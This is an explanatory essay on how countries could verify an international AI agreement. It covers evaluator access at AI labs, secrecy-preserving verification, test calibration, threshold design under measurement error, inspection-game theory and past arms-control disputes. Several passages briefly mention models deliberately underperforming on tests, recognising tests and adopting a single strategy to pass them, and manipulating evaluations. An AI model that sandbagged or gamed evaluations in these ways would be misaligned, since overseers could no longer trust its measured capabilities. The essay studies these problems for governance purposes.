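Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR's six staff publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

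Access to a company's private report can reveal uncertainty that the public version leaves out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

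If a treaty had set a threshold at exactly two, Anthropic's public statement would have placed the company on the permitted side, and the figure of 1.97 would technically have been consistent with that. But the private report shows that nobody could be confident which side the company was on. Outsiders learned this only because METR had seen the report, and Brinsa objects that they still had to accept the verdict without seeing most of the evidence.

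An evaluator can partly answer that objection by saying whether the missing material matters. For an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions:

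| Question | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| How long? | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Who chooses the staff? | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Who decides on further access? | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| What can OpenAI remove from the report? | It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
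| What can Transluce not publish? | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who sees the full report? | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Who hears disagreements? | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the same committee |

Transluce says the pilot's access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it, but agrees that it falls short.

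The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for classification disputes. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Under these terms, Transluce could have examined such a model and told the board committee about it, but could not have told the public or another government.

States have accepted resident inspectors before. Under START, each side kept staff outside certain missile plants around the clock, and they could inspect any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Smaller items, such as a briefcase, could pass unopened, which protected secrets. An AI model fits in a briefcase, so inspectors at an AI laboratory would need another way to decide what to ignore.

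### Why access that proves compliance exposes secrets

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, summarises their argument: a state wants enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war. If state A needs an amount of access *a* to trust state B, and B can safely allow at most *b*, an agreement is possible only if *a* ≤ *b*.

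The gap depends partly on the technology. Missile silos are large, do not move and look like nothing else, so states can count them by satellite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and an inspector has to enter the factory to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are easy to see, but one building may hold commercial work, permitted research and military projects. To check a training run, A might ask how many chips B has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, A would also learn how quickly B could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

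Daley claims that solving one part of this problem can make another worse. Better analysis lets A detect violations from less data, but it also lets A infer more secrets from whatever B provides, including stored data that A may examine with stronger AI years later. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, A needs access at level 6 and B will tolerate up to 7. New tools reduce A's need to 5, but B now fears what they could reveal and will tolerate only 4. Although monitoring has improved, no level of access now satisfies both parties, so they can no longer reach an agreement.

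Politics can widen the gap further. When B restricts access, some doubt about its compliance remains, and people in A who oppose the agreement can demand more intrusive checks to remove that doubt. Those checks increase B's fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

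The trade-off Daley describes is a risk, but it isn't inevitable. Tools that improve detection more than they improve spying would make agreement easier, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that verification may be workable despite the trade-off. It also argues that negative claims are harder to prove, a problem that access alone cannot solve. B can show A what Heron does much more easily than it can show that no stronger model exists.

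### Ways to reveal less

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others. The main proposals for protecting secrets fit these three categories fairly well.

Managed access is a form of oversight that limits what inspectors can see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. At an AI laboratory, B might let A's inspectors watch a test of Heron and read its records without seeing the training methods. The inspectors would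 still learn something, and B would have to trust them not to repeat it.

Shared test facilities rely on infrastructure instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. B could load Heron's weights, A could load its 100 break-ins, and both would receive only the score. The report also suggests using data centres that every party trusts not to leak, but calls this "a tall order". A and B would have to agree on who built the machines, and each would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in them.

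Cryptographic proof could reduce the need to trust the building. B would first publish a fingerprint of Heron's weights, and A would publish one of its tasks, so that neither could change them later. After the test, a mathematical proof would show that the fingerprinted model earned a particular score on the fingerprinted tasks, without disclosing the weights or the tasks. The idea has support in China as well as the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours such methods along with tests that third parties can repeat.

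Producing such a proof for a large model usually takes much more computation than running the test. The proof also shows only that the calculation was correct. Heron might still have underperformed deliberately, or B might have published the fingerprint of a weaker model than the one it uses.

Daley would require any of these systems to have "filterability", meaning that B should be able to check exactly what A collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he notes that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

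### What joint calibration of AI tests would involve

A and B could not use any of these methods to find out why their honest scores differ. They would need a joint exercise. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for such cooperation between rivals.

The two teams could start with a model whose weights are already public, so that neither has to reveal one of its own. Call it Stork. Each team would test Stork with its own setup and with the other's, using the same tasks and scoring rule. The results might look like this:

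| | A's setup | B's setup |
|---|---|---|
| A's team | 62 | 54 |
| B's team | 59 | 51 |

A's setup adds 8 points whichever team runs the test. With either setup, A's team scores 3 points higher than the other team, perhaps because it is better at elicitation. Together these differences account for the 11-point gap between Heron's two scores.

A and B would need many tasks to trust such figures. If each of the four runs used its own random sample of 100 tasks, the 8-point effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,070 tasks per run, though fewer should be enough if all four runs used the same tasks.

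They would also need more than one reference model like Stork. A correction for rock applies to every bomb tested at the same site, but a change of setup helps some AI models much more than others. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup added about 17 points to Claude Fable 5.2's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. If the 8-point correction varied that much between reference models, nobody could confidently apply it to Heron.

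AI tests also lack an independent measure like the crushed cable used to measure the explosive yield in 1988. The closest substitute would be copies of Stork that the organisers had trained to underperform by known amounts, much like the models in the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues.

Secrecy would limit the choice of tasks. The software that raises Heron's hacking score is a hacking tool, so A would not want to give it to B. The teams could begin with ordinary programming tasks, but a correction measured on those might not hold for break-ins. They could then move to older hacking tasks that use flaws companies have already fixed.

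Even companies in the same country have found this kind of cooperation difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Daley suggests that governments could start with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, but Daley wants short cycles for AI because each new generation of models could make the last corrections obsolete.

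## How should a threshold be written to allow for measurement error?

Even after a joint calibration, country A's and country B's tests would have some error, so a model that complies with their agreement would sometimes score above the limit. Drafters can decide in advance how often to allow this error and who bears the consequences of it.

### How often a fair test accuses a compliant party

Suppose the limit on the hacking test is still 50, and a company in B releases a model with a true score of 45. The true score is the average the model would get if A repeated the test many times. Single results follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what chance alone produces on a test of 150 break-ins. A false alarm occurs when a result is more than 5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, too high, which happens 10.6 percent of the time.

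If B's companies release 12 such models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.106)¹², or 74 percent. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that for an endless series of inspections, a test's average run length, the average number of inspections before an alarm, is enough to judge it. For B that is 9.5 models, so even if B never broke the agreement, it would face an accusation about every ten months.

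A could require two test results above 50 before accusing B. If the tests' errors are independent, a compliant model will exceed 50 on both only 1.1 percent of the time, which cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 13 percent. But A would also catch fewer violations. A single test catches a model with a true score of 55 in 89 percent of cases, and requiring two results above 50 lowers that to 80 percent.

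| When A responds | False alarm, one model at 45 | At least one false alarm in 12 models | Catches a model at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test above 50 | 10.6% | 74% | 89% |
| Two tests above 50, independent errors | 1.1% | 13% | 80% |
| Two tests above 50, half the error variance shared | 3.5% | 35% | 82% |
| Two tests above 50, identical errors | 10.6% | 74% | 89% |
| Average of two independent tests above 51.5 | 1.1% | 12% | 89% |

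Two tests that use the same tasks or software can both be wrong for the same reason, and the table shows how quickly this erodes the benefit of a second test. A flaw can also affect every model's score. If A's software gave each of B's models 3 extra points, two otherwise independent tests would produce at least one false alarm in 70 percent of years, nearly as often as a single test without the flaw.

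A flaw shared by all the tests can also hide a violation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that realises it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for all the tests. However many tests evaluators run, they can learn no more about the model from the combined results than they could from knowing that strategy.

Averaging the results is a better way to use two good tests, as the last row of the table shows. For the two hacking tests, it gives A about as few false alarms as requiring both to fail, without losing any detection. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) studies inspectors who measure a nuclear plant's stocks several times while its operator chooses when to remove material. If early detection doesn't matter and the errors follow a bell curve, the inspectors do best to add up the measurements and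 judge the total. But one badly broken test can distort an average. A faulty result of 65 and a correct one of 45 average 55, which would trigger a response, whereas the rule that both must fail would not.

### Margins and tiers

Parties weigh the two errors differently, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes about audits. They may therefore disagree about where to put a margin, which is the gap between the permitted level and the level that triggers a response.

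If A and B keep the limit at 50 but respond only above 55, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to 7 percent. The test then catches a model at 55 only half the time, so the error harms the countries that the model threatens. B could also abuse the margin by treating 55 as the real limit and aiming for 54. If A and B instead put the margin below the limit and respond above 45, they will catch 99 percent of models at 55 but also flag half the models at 45. The error then harms developers, and a cautious one would aim for 40 or less.

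Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts its margin below the limit. Its "alert thresholds" should flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment, and Google calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer". If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but a government under commercial pressure could do the same every time one of its models set off an alert. A treaty could require the other party's consent to any such change.

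Tiers reduce the harm each error does rather than the number of errors. A and B might require extra monitoring above 45, a joint retest above 50 and a suspension above 55. A compliant model with a true value of 45 would have an even chance of extra monitoring but only a 0.6 percent chance of suspension. A model with a true value of 55 would face suspension half the time and at least a retest 89 percent of the time. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, the "tracked" capability level, which leads to milder measures than a critical level does.

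Tiers frequently impose small burdens on compliant developers. A could abuse the lowest tier to inspect nearly everything B builds, and B could keep a dangerous model in the middle tier for months by arguing about the retest. A deadline for each tier would limit the delay.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes putting a tier well before the danger. The two countries would agree on early-warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, or unusual increases in computing. If the signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the approaching danger, both countries would slow or pause certain work. A false alarm would delay progress by some months. However, most of these signs have no agreed unit, so each country could find them in the other's laboratories but not in its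 own.

### Retests and several kinds of evidence

A mandatory retest requires fewer tests than testing every model twice, because only about 1.3 of B's 12 compliant models a year would fail the first test and need another. But a party may keep asking for retests until it gets the result it wants. A model at 55 has an 11 percent chance of passing any one test, but if one pass in three attempts is enough, its chance rises to 28 percent. A could similarly raise the chance that a model at 45 fails by demanding two more tests after it passed. The agreement should therefore set the number of retests in advance and count every result.

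Models also need retesting after they change. Google repeats its full assessment if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids needless tests, but without a fixed limit on how much further training is allowed before a retest, a developer could call every update minor.

Using several proxies helps if they have different flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends supplementing capability thresholds with evidence about a model's behaviour, how its developer governs it and whether outsiders can check it. It warns against merging these into one safety score, which would hide the reasons for the result. If A and B used a merged score, B could offset a dangerous hacking result with excellent record-keeping. Keeping the measures separate prevents that, but if any one of them can trigger a response, developers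 will face more false alarms.

Good proxies may also be scarce. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into six stages, from forming the idea to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If making the weapon succeeds once in a thousand attempts, even perfect help with planning cannot raise the overall chance above one in a thousand. A useful threshold would therefore measure help with the hardest stages. The researchers found no biological test that covers the whole chain, has support across companies and is hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones.

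### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Anterola and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5, along with Claude Opus 4, as a precautionary classification made in 2025 for biological risk. They also report that in Anthropic's trials, help from a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, multiplied participants' scores for laboratory protocols by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand as a warning level. Its successor was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the approach to 2 and the later decline may not have been real.

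To turn precaution into a treaty rule, the parties have to define "cannot rule out". Anterola and colleagues suggest simulating many estimates of how much a model improves an attacker's chances, then responding if the 90th percentile is above an agreed ratio. This means a one-in-ten chance that the improvement exceeds the ratio would be enough to trigger a response. They offer this as a target, since nobody yet has the estimates it needs.

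On the hacking test, a similar rule would restrict any model with a result above 44.9, because that result plus 1.28 standard deviations reaches 50. B's compliant model, with a true score of 45, would fail about half the time. A model would need a true score near 40 to pass nine times in ten, so developers would bear almost all of the burden of poor measurement.

The burden of proof could instead fall on A. To show with the same confidence that a model is over the limit, A would need a result above 55.1, and a model that is actually at 55 would test below that about half the time. If the result were between 44.9 and 55.1, neither side could prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof would lose.

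The burden of proof also determines who wants better tests. If B must prove compliance, it has a reason to pay for four independent tests instead of one. Averaging four tests reduces the standard deviation to 2, which raises the passing mark to 47.4, so a model at 45 would pass 89 percent of the time. If A must prove the violation, B benefits from noisy tests and has little reason to help improve them. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the party that controls the model.

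*How to Catch a GPU* describes shifting the burden to the operator when inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing. The operator switches the chips off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The owner loses the use of its chips even if it did nothing wrong, and a hostile inspector could prolong the doubt to keep a rival's data centre idle.

Some doubts will remain however hard B tries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows mathematically that, for any limit on the size of a test, a harmful behaviour can be so rare that failing to find it is not useful evidence of safety. A model that behaves dangerously once in 10,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without doing so. Requiring B to rule out such behaviour completely would therefore amount to a ban.

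A precautionary rule should therefore specify what evidence is enough to clear a model. It would also help if the restriction expired unless A produced new evidence. The expiry period would need to pause whenever B withheld access, because otherwise B could wait for the restriction to end.

### Setting the alarm level when the other side responds

The error rates above were calculated as if B's behaviour were fixed, but B can read the rules and decide whether cheating is worthwhile. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir model inspection as a statistical test against an opponent who acts strategically. Researchers began developing such models for arms control in the 1960s.

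The version in Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) gives the inspected country three possible outcomes besides quiet compliance. A false alarm costs it *f*, getting caught costs it *b*, and an undetected violation gains it *d*. If α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of a missed violation, the country expects to lose *f*α by complying. By cheating it expects to gain *d*β and lose *b*(1 − β). Cheating does not pay as long as

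*f*α ≤ *b*(1 − β) − *d*β.

Avenhaus concludes that the inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate that satisfies this condition, because a lower rate would fail to deter cheating and a higher one would produce more false accusations without deterring anything more. The condition also implies that false alarms weaken deterrence, since honest countries gain less from complying if they are often accused anyway.

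Suppose B must choose between a model at 45 and one at 55, and a false alarm costs B half as much as getting caught. The best alarm level then depends on how tempting the violation is:

| Gain from an undetected violation | Best alarm level | False alarm, one model at 45 | Catches a model at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the penalty | 55.0 | 0.6% | 50% |
| Four times the penalty | 51.6 | 5% | 81% |
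| Nine times the penalty | 49.7 | 12% | 91% |

Heavier penalties therefore let A tolerate a higher alarm level and accuse fewer innocent developers. Wagman argues similarly, without the mathematics, that cheating has to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

In practice, inspectors usually adopt a conventional false-alarm rate, such as 1 or 5 percent, because the best rate depends on both sides' gains and losses, which are hard to know (Avenhaus and Krieger, *Inspection Games over Time*, 2020). But using a conventional rate still involves an assumption about those gains. In this example, a 5 percent rate deters B only if an undetected violation is worth no more than about four times the penalty, and a 1 percent rate only if it is worth no more than about 1.3 times the penalty.

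The result also requires A to commit in advance. If A were certain that B complied, it could avoid false alarms by not testing, and B could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that steady compliance is not a stable outcome when the inspector can skip verification in this way, but becomes one if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the alarm level beforehand. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) extends this to a limited number of inspections and finds that the inspected party behaves legally as long as some remain, so B should never know that it has had its last inspection.

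The model assumes a clear violation. A developer that aimed for 51 instead of 55 would trigger an alarm set at 51.6 only 44 percent of the time, and no reasonable alarm level distinguishes 51 from 49. So A and B would have to set the limit low enough that a small excess would do little harm.

### Precise rules, broad standards and technical annexes

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content drafters fix in advance, from standards, which officials interpret case by case. "A score above 50" is a rule, while Google's 2025 threshold for hacking, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", is a standard. Developers can predict how a rule will apply, but it will give the wrong result in unusual cases, and they can design models to fall just under it. A standard can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but each decision may start a new argument, and whoever misjudged the interpretation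 bears the consequences. Powerful governments can also more easily interpret a standard in their own favor. A rule is better for frequent decisions, such as a dozen releases a year, because it avoids an argument over each one. A standard is better for rare and varied events such as AI incidents.

Some company policies are written like rules but don't state a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one for promising to test models on public biology questions without stating what accuracy would be concerning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Whether a model crosses the threshold could depend on the user's skill.

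A precisely worded threshold can still be hard to measure. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. To compare companies' hacking thresholds with such figures, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each does. If all three estimates are 50 percent too high, the result is more than three times the true value. Even the present damage from cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

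A and B could put a standard in the treaty's main text, such as a ban on models that can carry out major attacks with little human help, and put the rule in a technical annex. The annex would specify the tasks, the test setup, the limit of 50, the alarm level and the number of retests. Each country usually has to ratify a change to a treaty's main text, often by a vote in its legislature, but governments can agree in advance to a quicker procedure for changing technical details.

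The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes to its annexes easier than amendments. An amendment needs a majority of all parties at a special conference, with no party voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. A technical change to an annex takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If one objects, the parties decide at their next regular conference, and no legislature has to ratify the result. In 2019 the parties added Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of chemicals, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

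Officials could abuse this convenience by raising the limit from 50 to 90 and calling it a technical change, which would leave the main text intact but meaningless. The treaty could prevent this by capping how much the limit in the annex can change at each review, for instance at 5 points.

Reviews at fixed dates make a change look less like it was made to suit a particular model. They are also hard to avoid in AI, where even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may evolve, as AI Frontiers notes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A review that tightens the limit puts developers that planned for the old one at a disadvantage, and they may rush to release models beforehand. A review that comes too late leaves people exposed to models that the old limit should have caught. The parties also need to settle which limit applies if they cannot agree at a review.

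The baseline for judging new models matters as much as how often the parties meet. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that company frameworks often compare a new model with existing ones, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. For example, if each annual review let developers go 5 points above the best released model, and they used the full allowance every time, the limit would rise from 50 to 70 in four years without any violation. Comparing models with what attackers can do without AI would avoid this.

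## Why do some agreements survive such disputes while others collapse?

However carefully countries A and B write their limit, one will eventually accuse the other of crossing it. Such an accusation ended the INF Treaty, but other agreements have survived equally serious ones. In 1983 the United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, which clearly broke the ABM Treaty, yet the treaty stayed in force until 2002. Scholars disagree about how much a treaty's survival depends on the threat of punishment.

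### Detection without a penalty

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought the debate of his day put too much stress on catching violators. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He published an article on the subject in 1961, which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

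Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent because it lets the cheater reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violation is worth 10 if nobody notices, the chance of detection is 80 percent, and restoration cancels the gain. The cheater then gains 2 on average and cannot lose. To deter the violation, the injured country would have to add a penalty of more than 2.5 to restoration.

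Punishment also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", meaning higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race. He expected public outrage to fade and governments to protect other policies they cared about more. The 9M729 dispute fits this prediction. The United States first accused Russia publicly more than three years before it sanctioned two Russian companies in December 2017.

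### Are most violations deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that punishment matters so much, because they think governments seldom set out to break a treaty. In their view, governments more often fall short because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or they need more time. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help.

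Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on main highways, and the police mostly accept it. A treaty can likewise work without full compliance, as long as compliance stays at an "acceptable" level, which depends on how much a violation would harm the other parties.

Chayes and Chayes's account of American missile defence tests shows how an honest government can still alarm its rival. In the 1980s a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against internal rules for complying with the ABM Treaty. The rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the design features that made a test legal. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. If a government cleared its own AI models with unpublished tests, other countries would likewise have to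 trust a judgment they might not be able to check.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a good compliance record may only mean that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. They measure difficulty by a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was shallow by that measure because it would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

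Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In an example with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent, Downs and colleagues calculate that a 5 percent cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and that even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. They find the same pattern in real trade agreements. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation.

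The INF, CFE and START treaties are hard for this theory to explain, since they required deep cuts without much formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made many of those cuts anyway. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty, so a treaty's depth is hard to measure.

### Why a compliant partner must sometimes face punishment

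Penalties are harder to use when the evidence is unreliable. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) includes imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. Downs and Rocke later studied cooperation under such conditions with a kind of model economists had used for price-fixing cartels. In the model, each government sees only a noisy signal of the other's actions. If the signal passes a set level, both stop cooperating for a fixed period and then start again.

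Suppose governments A and B each gain 3 a year while both comply and 1 a year without an agreement. A government that cheats gains 5 that year. An alarm occurs in 10 percent of years when both comply and in 80 percent of years when one cheats. After an alarm, both suspend the agreement.

If neither side cheats, they cooperate for ten years, on average, before each false alarm. With a two-year suspension, the average cycle lasts twelve years and brings each side 10 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 32, or 2.67 a year. Cheating once brings an extra 2 but raises the chance of a suspension by 70 percentage points. A suspension means a loss of 2 × (2.67 − 1) = 3.33, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.7 × 3.33 = 2.33, slightly more than the gain.

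| Length of suspension | Average yearly benefit if both comply | Expected loss from cheating once | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.82 | 1.27 | No |
| 2 years | 2.67 | 2.33 | Yes |
| 5 years | 2.33 | 4.67 | Yes |
| 10 years | 2.00 | 7.00 | Yes |

A two-year suspension is the best choice here. One year is too short to deter cheating, while longer suspensions lose more years of cooperation to false alarms. A permanent suspension would also deter cheating, but the first false alarm would end the agreement, probably within about ten years.

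In the model, the threat of a two-year suspension leaves neither government with a reason to cheat, so both can work out that an alarm is almost certainly false. They still have to suspend the agreement, because a government that expected its partner to excuse every alarm would start to cheat. Voters and legislators might find that hard to accept, and might also refuse to resume cooperation with a country that their own government had just penalised. The INF Treaty provided for talks and for withdrawal, but not for a limited suspension.

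### Four disputes that did not end the agreement at the time

The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty's rule on where to put early-warning radars, since it stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level, and made resolving it a condition for progress on future arms agreements. In 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Chayes and Chayes note that the Reagan administration never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the violation.

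Tolerance may also encourage a country to go further. The Soviet Union built radars up to 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged Soviet planners to build the next one even farther inland.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether the SS-25 was a new missile under SALT II. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments had said they would observe it. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had used its allowance on the SS-24. An altered missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it could deliver) differed from the old one's by more than 5 percent. From 1984 the Reagan administration argued that the SS-25 was a second new type. Moscow called it a modernised version of the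 SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, and said the Americans had underestimated the older missile's throw-weight.

The United States and the Soviet Union never settled their dispute over the SS-25 under SALT II. President Reagan kept to the treaty's limits in 1985, but in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them, citing Soviet violations. By then the agreement would have expired under its own terms. The START treaty of 1991 included the SS-25 in its limits and defined new types with wider margins, such as 10 percent for length and launch weight.

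New START, which followed in 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers. In February 2018 the United States declared exactly 800. It left out 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52 bombers because it had converted them so they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. Counting them would have brought the total to 897. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions and objected that the United States might reverse them. The United States replied that the treaty required it to make the systems incapable of nuclear use, not to make the change irreversible. The parties discussed the complaint in the treaty's consultative commission without resolving it, but still extended the treaty for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

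The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived a dispute over a small excess of heavy water. Reactors that use heavy water can produce plutonium for bombs, so Iran agreed to export any it did not need. The text of the deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 in November. Iran argued that 130 was an estimate and not a strict cap, but within weeks of the second measurement it shipped 11 tonnes to Oman. The deal continued until May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits.

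### What separates survival from collapse

| Dispute | Did both sides still want the limits? | Could the accused fix the problem? | Were the talks private? | Did outside powers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Mostly | Yes, by demolishing the radar | Partly, but the charge was public | Little |
| SS-25 | The United States less and less | Only by giving up a major missile | Partly, but the charge was public | Little |
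| Converted launchers | Yes, in 2021 | Yes, with further changes | Mostly | Little |
| Heavy water | Yes, in 2016 | Yes, by exporting it | Partly, but inspectors' figures were public | Yes, Oman took the excess |
| 9M729 | Doubtful | Yes, but Russia refused to destroy it | At first | Yes, China's missiles were outside the treaty |

The best explanation for the different outcomes is whether both sides still wanted the limits. The Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow its missile defence programme rather than withdraw, which suggests that withdrawing would have done it too much political damage at home. The signatories of the CFE Treaty settled the 1991 dispute over Soviet naval tanks at a time when they all wanted the treaty to come into force. Trump withdrew from the Iran deal without needing an Iranian violation to justify it.

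Saying that an agreement survived because governments wanted it is circular if its survival is the only evidence that they did. Evidence from before the dispute avoids that problem. Anderson and Nelson (2019) report in *The INF Treaty* that Russia's Sergei Ivanov raised the possibility of leaving the treaty in talks with American officials in 2005, about three years before the first test of the disputed 9M729 missile. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to join the ban, without success. By 2017 six countries had missiles with ranges between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of those missiles could reach Russia, and China's also threatened American bases and ships.

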